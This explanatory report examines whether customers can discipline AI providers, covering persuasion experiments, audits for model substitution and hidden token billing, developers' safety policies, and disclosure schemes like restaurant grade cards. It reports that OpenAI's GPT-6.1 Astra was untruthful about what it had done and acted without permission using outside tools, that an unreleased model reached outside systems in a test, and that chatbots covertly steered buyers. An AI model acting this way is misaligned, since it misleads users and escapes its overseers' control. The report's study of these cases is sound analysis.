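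Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot showed those books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent did. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, 61.2 percent did, and only 22 percent of them said they had noticed any bias. When it also had instructions to hide the persuasion, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, and 15 percent said they had noticed bias. The results were much the same for all five AI models in the study.

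The steering did the readers little harm. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. People who had been persuaded were as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and after learning about the steering, only about 5 percent of participants changed their minds and took the money. A seller of bad products could use the same method, but if these readers are typical, a seller who steers people towards decent products has little to fear from being found out.

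Labels have had mixed results. In the e-book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a blunter message and found that people were less easily persuaded when they were told that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and saw a banner throughout the conversation. That experiment dealt with opinions rather than purchases, which may explain part of the difference, since people may guard an opinion more carefully than a choice between two books they haven't read.

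### Is this the model the buyer paid for?

Businesses usually buy access to an AI model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model text and receive replies. They choose a model by name and pay for each *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word, but they cannot see which model produced a reply.

A dishonest provider could therefore substitute something cheaper, such as a smaller model from the same family. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that the provider could do this for only some requests. If it sent one request in ten to a model that cost a tenth as much to run, it would save 9 percent of its computing costs, and no single reply would reveal the substitution.

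Providers can also switch models openly. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of stronger and weaker models, with a "router" that picked one for each question. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users had assumed it was a single model. Wu notes that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might move a sensitive or emotional conversation from the model the user had selected to another. OpenAI had announced this and gave safety as the reason, so it is not the same as fraud. But users who had missed the announcement could only guess at the change from how the answers read.

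An auditor can use statistics to check whether a provider has secretly substituted another model for the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the task as sending the provider many prompts, then deciding whether the replies could plausibly have come from the advertised model. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so an auditor with a trusted copy of the advertised model can calculate how likely that model would be to write each reply. Replies from a different model tend to be less likely.

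Substitute models are hard to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is. These settings also change how surprising the replies are. *API-TAIL* distinguishes a substitute from a change of settings by looking at individual replies. A change of settings shifts the whole batch together, while a substitute writes some replies that are unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a provider swapped the model for a tenth of requests, the test caught at least 69 percent of cases for 13 of the 16 substitutes tried.

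That is impressive for such a faint signal, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone. If 50 of 1,000 providers cheated in this way, a test that catches 69 percent of cheats would find about 35 of them but could also flag as many as 66 honest firms, so most of the accusations could be false. As with dishonest reviews, false alarms weaken the reward for being honest, so an auditor would need to repeat the test or find other evidence before publishing names.

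*AgentProv* (2026) instead looks at how a model chooses among software tools. Many businesses now let models act as agents that make these choices, and each model has its own habits. The test gives the paid service and a trusted reference the same situations and compares their patterns of choices. It detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs tried.

Both tests need a trustworthy reference. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published it, an auditor can download and run it to check a company that sells access to it. If the model is closed, the only reference is usually the developer's own service. The auditor can then catch a reseller that serves something else under the developer's name, but not a developer that quietly changes what it serves to everyone.

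Bills are even harder to check. Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers typically charge for every token of this reasoning but show the customer only a summary or nothing at all, partly so that rivals can't train their own models on the full text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a call that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. According to *CoIn* (2025), these hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one. At ten to one, a provider that overstated the hidden tokens by 20 percent would raise the bill by 18 percent without changing the answer the customer sees.

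Researchers have proposed several checks. *CoIn* lets an outside auditor verify the count without reading the reasoning, and *Predictive Auditing* estimates how much reasoning a question should have needed. But *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three leading methods and showed how a dishonest provider could get round them. Because the reasoning is secret, an auditor has to rely on evidence that the provider supplies or can influence, which limits what an audit can prove. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds that a service may charge for unnecessary calls to other models, or use a cheaper tool than the customer expects. These papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but not that any particular provider does it.

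### Buyers who run their own tests

A business that spends heavily on AI can protect itself much better than someone asking a chatbot about a rash. Without an outside audit or inside knowledge, it can test the model every week on a fixed set of questions from its own work, with known answers. Suppose the model it pays for gets 90 percent of them right. If the provider secretly replaced it with one that gets 80 percent right, a test of about 70 questions would catch the change four times out of five, with a one-in-20 risk of a false alarm.

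If the provider made the swap for only one request in ten, accuracy would fall to 89 percent, and the business would need about 5,700 questions to catch it as reliably. Its own tests could easily miss this. But the business would lose little in quality, so the main harm would be overpaying.

Business buyers can also send the same work to two suppliers and compare the results. If one supplier gets worse, they can move work to the other without finding and approving a new one. Switching still takes work, because a company that has tuned its instructions to one model has to adjust and retest them for the next. Some of the #Keep4o protesters had built their working routines around GPT-4o and described losing it as a serious disruption. OpenAI also sells dated versions of models that do not change through its API, which protects buyers from unannounced updates. But Wu found that OpenAI had never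 offered a dated copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had been talking to.

Complaints from professional users can be effective. After developers said that GPT-5 performed worse than they expected, OpenAI said within days that it had fixed faults in the router and raised usage limits. Public benchmarks give many models the same problems, which helps smaller buyers who can't afford their own tests, because a model that is weak at coding will get a low score that buyers and competitors can see. Researchers can also test for faults that users miss. Cheng and colleagues' measure of sycophancy is in effect a public benchmark, and Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

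A benchmark score describes only the model that the testers reached, and a provider that recognised the test could give them better service than it gives paying customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* therefore requires audits to work even when the provider takes countermeasures. Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by using prompts that look like ordinary business requests.

Business buyers also test for what matters to them. A bank that buys a model for its investment chatbot will want to know whether the answers are quick, polite and legally safe, and whether customers buy its funds. In the Bayreuth experiment, one chatbot presented itself as the bank's, and nearly two thirds of the investors it steered towards the worse fund chose that fund. It would easily have passed the bank's sales test. The bank's tests and its freedom to switch suppliers would help it get an effective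 chatbot, but they would not protect those investors.

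## Does customer pressure make AI developers keep their own safety rules?

A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it doesn't learn who inside the developer can use the model with its safeguards off, or what stronger models the developer keeps to itself. Developers have written their own rules for these matters, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both policies set *thresholds*, levels of capability or risk at which the company promises to take further precautions. This is *self-governance*, in which a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. American developers rely on it heavily because the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

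### The case for self-governance

Developers argue that customers want reliable models. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said at a WIRED event in December 2025 that nobody asks for a less safe product, and compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. A company that buys an AI agent to pay its invoices doesn't want one that makes up payments.

A public failure can also be expensive. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard turned out to contain a false claim about a space telescope. Some of the fall may have been a reaction to Microsoft, which had demonstrated its own AI search engine the day before.

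Safety commitments might also win business, which would push rivals to match them. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". It published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, so competition may not have been the main reason they published. OpenAI now proposes that the leading developers write shared standards as "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". It also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development.

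Developers also have a lot to lose. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at three to four times a year for OpenAI and about ten times for Anthropic. In the earlier formula, growth makes honesty more valuable because most of a growing firm's business lies in the future.

### Harms that customers would not punish

This reasoning works well for invoices, but developers' safety policies deal mainly with other harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Most victims of an epidemic would be third parties, and British firms that harmed third parties suffered almost no reputational loss.

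Investigators might also struggle to find out whose model was involved. Someone planning an attack could question three chatbots and a downloaded model, and his use of the downloaded model would leave no record with any company. The attack might come years after the developer skipped a safeguard, when the managers responsible had left.

The threat of being ruined by a catastrophe may not make a developer keep its safety rules, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could add $10 billion to its value by skipping a safeguard, at a one in 1,000 risk of a disaster costing the world $20 trillion. Even if everyone would know whom to blame, the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion, so skipping the safeguard pays, even though the world's expected loss is $20 billion.

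A developer may also have a short time horizon. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Managers who believed this would have less reason to worry about keeping customers for a decade. They would resemble the firm in Klein and Leffler's model that knows which period is its last and so has no reputation worth protecting.

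These arguments assume that managers care only about money. Many people at AI companies say they joined to make the technology safe, and a disaster would hurt them too. They may keep their safety rules for those reasons, with customer pressure playing little part.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help.

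Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed: it was not always truthful with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. She said OpenAI wanted development to be "safe no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

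Customers couldn't have known about these faults, because none of them had used the model. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the *Journal* reported it, although Jain's interview suggests the company was willing to explain itself.

If OpenAI had released the model, however, many customers would soon have found out. A programmer notices when an agent deletes a folder she never mentioned, and an office manager notices when an email the agent reported sending never arrives. These faults hurt the paying customer, who knows whose model she was using. Market discipline should therefore work in a case like Astra, and fear of customers' reactions could explain the decision on its own.

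OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. Over the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

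That was a costly response to an incident outside OpenAI's own customer base. But Hugging Face is a well-known company that could get public attention, unlike a job applicant who never learns why she was ranked last. OpenAI's customers also had reason to worry, since many of them give its agents access to their computers.

OpenAI's 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave a second reason for the new safeguards. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was by then rewriting. A company that rewrites its rules as a model approaches one of their limits may be tightening or loosening them, and few customers could tell which.

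Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also fairly cheap. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so customers had new models to pay for. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. At the growth rates Todd gives, delaying OpenAI's whole business by a month would reduce its revenue by about a tenth at every later date, and shelving one model must have cost much less.

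On the day of the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any leading-edge reinforcement learning run continues. It described full "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

### An acceleration that customers could not see

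Anthropic's policy treats AI's contribution to AI research as a danger in itself, because new models could arrive faster than anyone can check them. According to Cotra, the company's threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, gave outside evaluators a fuller account of the speed-up than it gave the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The table shows them alongside what Anthropic and METR published later.

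| Date in 2026 | Source | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private report | Best estimate just below 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed" it |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Models improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI |
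| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Threshold met, based on what the company expects from future models |

METR spent about 11 weeks on its study, using staff interviews, training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of the team estimated a doubling compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Different assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The speed-up may also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

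Customers could hardly have worked this out from Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Most customers would also have no reason to leave, since faster research brings them better products sooner. In the earlier formula, *p* and *s* were both close to zero.

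In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty most relevant to whether the company had reached its own limit.

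Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

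The reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up research could help less careful developers too. But they would also help competitors win customers. Competition normally strengthens market discipline by letting customers leave, but here it gave Anthropic a reason to withhold evidence about safety.

The episode also supports the case for self-governance. In May METR (2026) criticised the evidence for a similar conclusion in Anthropic's February report, partly because that evidence relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access a few months later, while preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. It also had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and redacted nothing. Earlier in the year Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined Anthropic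 in a pilot assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic probably did not let METR in to win customers. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. METR's findings gave him evidence to show governments and rivals.

### Eleven months without filters

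The same August report disclosed a failure that no customer could have noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the cause as a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. They had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

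When Anthropic found the gap, it searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the lapse is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it wrote that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. It raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

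The filters stayed on for ordinary customers' conversations throughout, so the lapse put the public at risk without making the product those customers bought any worse. The company found the problem, decided how serious it had been and chose to publish it. Otherwise, outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

Anthropic also had a copy of its model Mythos 5 check a draft of the report's section on misalignment against internal records. The model's review called the section candid and largely faithful overall. But it described one part as more reassuring than the full record supports, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but went ahead with the report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can demand an outside audit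 of these reports but had not done so.

### How well companies keep their promises

Single episodes may not be typical, so researchers have also scored groups of companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government from 2023 onwards, including promises to test models before release and to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They turned each promise into criteria and scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

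The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

A company that scores zero may still protect its weights well without disclosing how. But customers see only what companies disclose, so the scores are a fair measure of the information customers have. They can't reward a company for keeping a promise if it gives them no evidence that it has.

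The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The July 2025 index graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep much more powerful AI under control. The institute's own views probably influenced its choice of indicators, but, as in the White House study, companies did worst on safety work that brings their customers no direct benefit.

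### When a company loosens its rules

If customers enforced safety policies, a company that weakened one should lose some business. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone while others went on could leave the world less safe. Its new policy made less binding commitments but added the regular public risk reports that later revealed the filter lapse.

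Anthropic also later changed two thresholds. The one for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concludes that its models don't meet the new threshold but acknowledges that they may give some attackers significant help. So the models might well have met the old threshold.

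Other companies have done similar things. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation that normally accompanies a new model, and published the documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul.

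None of these companies seems to have suffered commercially for it. Google's Gemini app had about 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and 650 million by October. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd's figures. This growth could hide the loss of some cautious customers, but if there were many such customers, a rival would have had good reason to advertise stricter rules.

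### When users did leave

Three days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, customers reacted strongly to a different issue, an AI company's dealings with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.

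The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295 percent more often on 28 February than the day before. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37 percent on 27 February and by a further 51 percent on 28 February, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT soon counted more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only signed up or shared the campaign.

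These numbers are smaller than they look. A one-day rise of 295 percent adds about as many uninstalls as three ordinary days. Even if all 1.5 million participants had left for good, they would have been about one in 600 of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. Uninstall counts also don't show how many people cancelled a subscription or came back a month later.

The reaction still seems to have influenced OpenAI. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans. Many OpenAI employees had also objected, so pressure from users may not have been the only cause.

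Users moved partly on behalf of third parties, which customers rarely do. But unlike the filter lapse, this quarrel was front-page news, and anyone could understand it without technical knowledge. Readers knew which company had done what, and a free rival had just taken the opposite position. Many Americans could also imagine themselves under surveillance, and some were probably expressing an opinion about the president. Very few users can have joined Claude because of the details of its developer's safety policy, which had become weaker that same week.

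The dispute also shows that customers can press a developer to abandon its rules. The Defense Department, a customer with a contract worth up to $200 million, punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction. Anthropic accepted the loss, which would have been harder for a company with fewer other customers.

### One accident, many reputations

Customers who can't tell developers' safety practices apart may judge them all together. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), Jean Tirole modelled groups in which outsiders see only part of each member's record and rely on the group's reputation for the rest. Members of a trusted group are given valuable work, which they could lose if caught cheating. In a distrusted group, even honest members aren't offered that work, so they gain little from being honest. A burst of cheating can therefore leave a group, including its newcomers, distrusted long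 after the cheats have gone.

Suppose there are five AI developers of equal size, and a serious accident at any of them would cost the industry $50 billion in lost business. The public blames AI in general, so each developer loses $10 billion. A safeguard costs a developer $200 million and cuts the chance of an accident there by one percentage point. It would save the industry $500 million on average but save that developer only $100 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

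Now suppose people can partly trace the accident, so that half of the loss falls on the developer at fault and all five developers share the rest. The developer at fault then loses $30 billion, so the safeguard saves it $300 million on average and is worth buying.

When the public can't tell the companies apart, each has a reason to police the others. If all five bought the safeguard, each would spend $200 million and save $500 million. But any one company would do even better by breaking its promise to buy it, since it would keep $200 million and lose only $100 million. Such an agreement works only if somebody checks. The chemical and nuclear industries both tried this kind of self-regulation, but they differed greatly in how much they checked.

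It is also uncertain whether customers would blame other developers for one developer's accident. A developer might instead win customers who leave a rival after an accident, just as AMD may gain when Intel has bad news. It would then have less reason to help that rival prevent accidents.

Anthropic's filter lapse gives a small example of free-riding. The company disclosed it partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Perhaps the others checked and found nothing. Even so, they got the warning without the press coverage that Anthropic received.

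### Who else can press a developer?

Employees know about problems that customers can't see, and they are hard to replace. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up. A developer that drives away its best researchers over safety could therefore fall behind. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the company's official estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, and the company did raise it.

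Staff don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many believed in his leadership, but employees also held shares they would soon be able to sell at a high price.

Six months later Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic. That month the news site Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. Such agreements make customers less likely to hear about misconduct.

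Investors can learn things that customers can't, because American law penalises companies that mislead investors when selling shares. Anthropic's filings described the acceleration more candidly in November than its public report had in August, although the models had also improved in between. But investors have little reason to want a developer to slow down. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before may be more dangerous, but it is also a better investment. Whether investors care about harm to outsiders depends largely on whether somebody can make the company pay for it.

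Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing harm to outsiders, because they pay when an injured third party wins in court. They could charge careless developers more, insist on inspections, or refuse the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims related to AI from some policies. With an exclusion, the business that uses AI pays for accidents itself, which may make it more careful, but no insurer then inspects its safeguards.

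Governments can put the most pressure on AI developers, and their rules already overlap with some of the companies' own. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It described some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law requires. OpenAI remains free to change those, but any changes to the rest must stay within the law. Governments can also demand evidence. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence that METR had seen but could not publish.

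## Which outside checks make customers' trust more effective?

Even if Congress obtained the evidence that METR saw at Anthropic, customers would still need a way to learn what it meant and a reason to act on it. In the earlier formula, honesty pays only while *c*, the gain from cheating, stays below a threshold that rises with *p*, the chance that customers find out, and *s*, the share of its margin that the firm then loses. Disclosure rules and outside testers mainly raise *p* and shorten the delay before exposure. Courts and insurers reduce *c*, so they can work even when no customer leaves.

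### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years without posting the results where diners could see them. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted for grade cards. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Cards for scores below 70 showed the number instead of a letter.

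In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) matched inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants to find out what the cards changed. Inspectors came at random times, so some restaurants got their cards earlier than others. Cities within the county also made posting compulsory on different dates, and until then each restaurant could decide whether to show its card.

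Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene changed. Where posting was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7 percent at A restaurants and 0.7 percent at B restaurants, and lowered it by about 1 percent at C restaurants. Average hygiene scores rose by 5.3 percent, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored.

Losing 5 percent of its revenue can take away a large share of a restaurant's profit. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year. Suppose it makes 5 cents of profit on each dollar of sales but keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar, because its rent stays the same. Dropping from an A to a B would reduce its annual sales by about $13,000 and its annual profit by $3,900, or 30 percent. Inspectors came about twice a year, so the loss would start soon after the kitchen got dirty.

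The restaurant hygiene cards helped at every step between a harm and a lost customer. An inspector noticed the dirt, the card showed which restaurant had it, and diners saw the card while they could still eat elsewhere. Few other disclosures do all three.

It is much less certain that the cards reduced illness. Jin and Leslie also found that they cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, and nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced that result but attributed it to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which had hit southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions were already falling as the outbreak faded, and the original method showed almost the same drop in southern Californian counties that had not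 changed their grading.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) noted that hospital admissions in Los Angeles still fell markedly compared with central and northern California, and suggested that the grade cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) doubted this, asking in the title of their response whether grading in Los Angeles had immediately cut illness by 20 percent across all of southern California. A restaurant chain might have cleaned up all its branches at once, but an independent restaurant in the next county had little new reason to improve. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores.

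Inspectors can also inflate the scores, and diners learn little from an A if nearly every restaurant has one. After the grade cards came in, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, which could mean cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in grading, including inflated grades in San Diego.

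Inspections also cost money, and Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 of them in 2003. But the county already inspected restaurants before it had cards, and the cards cost little to print. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain and having regular customers both gave restaurants reason to keep clean, though franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name and do less themselves. The cards still brought a significant improvement beyond the effect of ordinary reputation.

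Where restaurants could choose whether to post their hygiene grades, those with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners assumed a restaurant without a posted grade hadn't been inspected yet. Customers may be similarly charitable to an AI developer that publishes no safety report, since few of them know that its rivals publish one.

### Labels on personalised prices

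New York has required a much less informative label since 10 November 2025. Kelley Drye's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* explains that a business must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" near any price it sets that way. The law covers any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, so a company can't avoid the label by removing names and email addresses. This closes the gap that critics saw in Delta's denial. Insurers and some financial companies are exempt.

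The label helps with tracing because a shopper who sees an odd price learns that her data affected it. But she doesn't learn whether she is paying more or less than other people, or which data the seller used. If every large shop displays the same sentence, she has no better shop to switch to, so *s* barely changes. And the law would not require the label for Instacart's price tests if, as the company maintains, they used no personal data.

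The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued in court that the state was forcing businesses to express a misleading opinion. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the challenge and found the statement factual and uncontroversial. An accurate statement can still mislead, however. A shopper might turn down a loyalty discount because the label makes it look like a trick.

The penalties are also weak. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation, but must first order the business to stop and give it time to comply. A business that adds the label in that time can keep what it had already earned, unless another consumer law applies.

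Other governments have since acted on personalised pricing. In August 2026 the FTC took the position that companies must disclose it, according to Consumer Reports' *Is That Price Personalized?* (2026). Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have gone beyond disclosure by restricting how sellers use shoppers' personal data to set prices (Associated Press, *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools*, 2026). A restriction does not depend on shoppers reading a label or leaving, because it is meant to remove the gain *c*. But someone still has to catch sellers who ignore it, which takes the kind of evidence Delta's passengers could not collect.

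An experiment suggests that buyers who know how a seller sets prices may change their buying behavior without leaving the seller. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, offered people a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds, starting at $7. The price rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. Participants knew that an algorithm set the price but not what rule it followed. Some groups also learned that their decisions could change later prices.

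Suppose the card is worth $8.50 to someone, and each round is equally likely to count for her payment. If she buys whenever the price is below $8.50, she buys at $7 and $8, refuses at $9 and buys again at $8, gaining $2.50 in total. If she refuses the first two offers, she can buy at $5 and then at $6, gaining $6 in total.

Some participants did hold back in this way, and more so when Porat told them that their decisions mattered. There was also some evidence that disclosure harmed participants by leading them to pass up cards priced below what the cards were worth to them. Participants whom Porat allowed to delete their data used that right shrewdly, deleting records of purchases and keeping records of refusals.

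Real pricing software is harder to outwit. It may use hundreds of signals, and a shopper who declines an offer can't be sure that the next one will be lower. New York's label doesn't show her which of her actions affect the price. A vaguer label might even help the seller. If shops could choose their own wording, many people might mistake a price labeled "appropriate for you" for a bargain.

### Denial rates that few shoppers can use

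Since March 2026, American health insurers in several government programs have had to publish how often they refuse prior authorization. The federal agency that wrote the rule expected people to use the figures when choosing a plan. KFF collected the first set and found them hard to use because insurers published them in different formats and in different places on their websites. KFF's researchers never found some of the figures, including those for CVS plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people buy their own insurance.

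Even people who find the figures learn little from them. Insurers can publish percentages without the underlying counts, so an insurer that reports granting 0 percent of appeals may have rejected every appeal or received none. Each insurer also reports one combined rate for all medical services, which would have hidden the rise in UnitedHealthcare's refusals of skilled nursing care.

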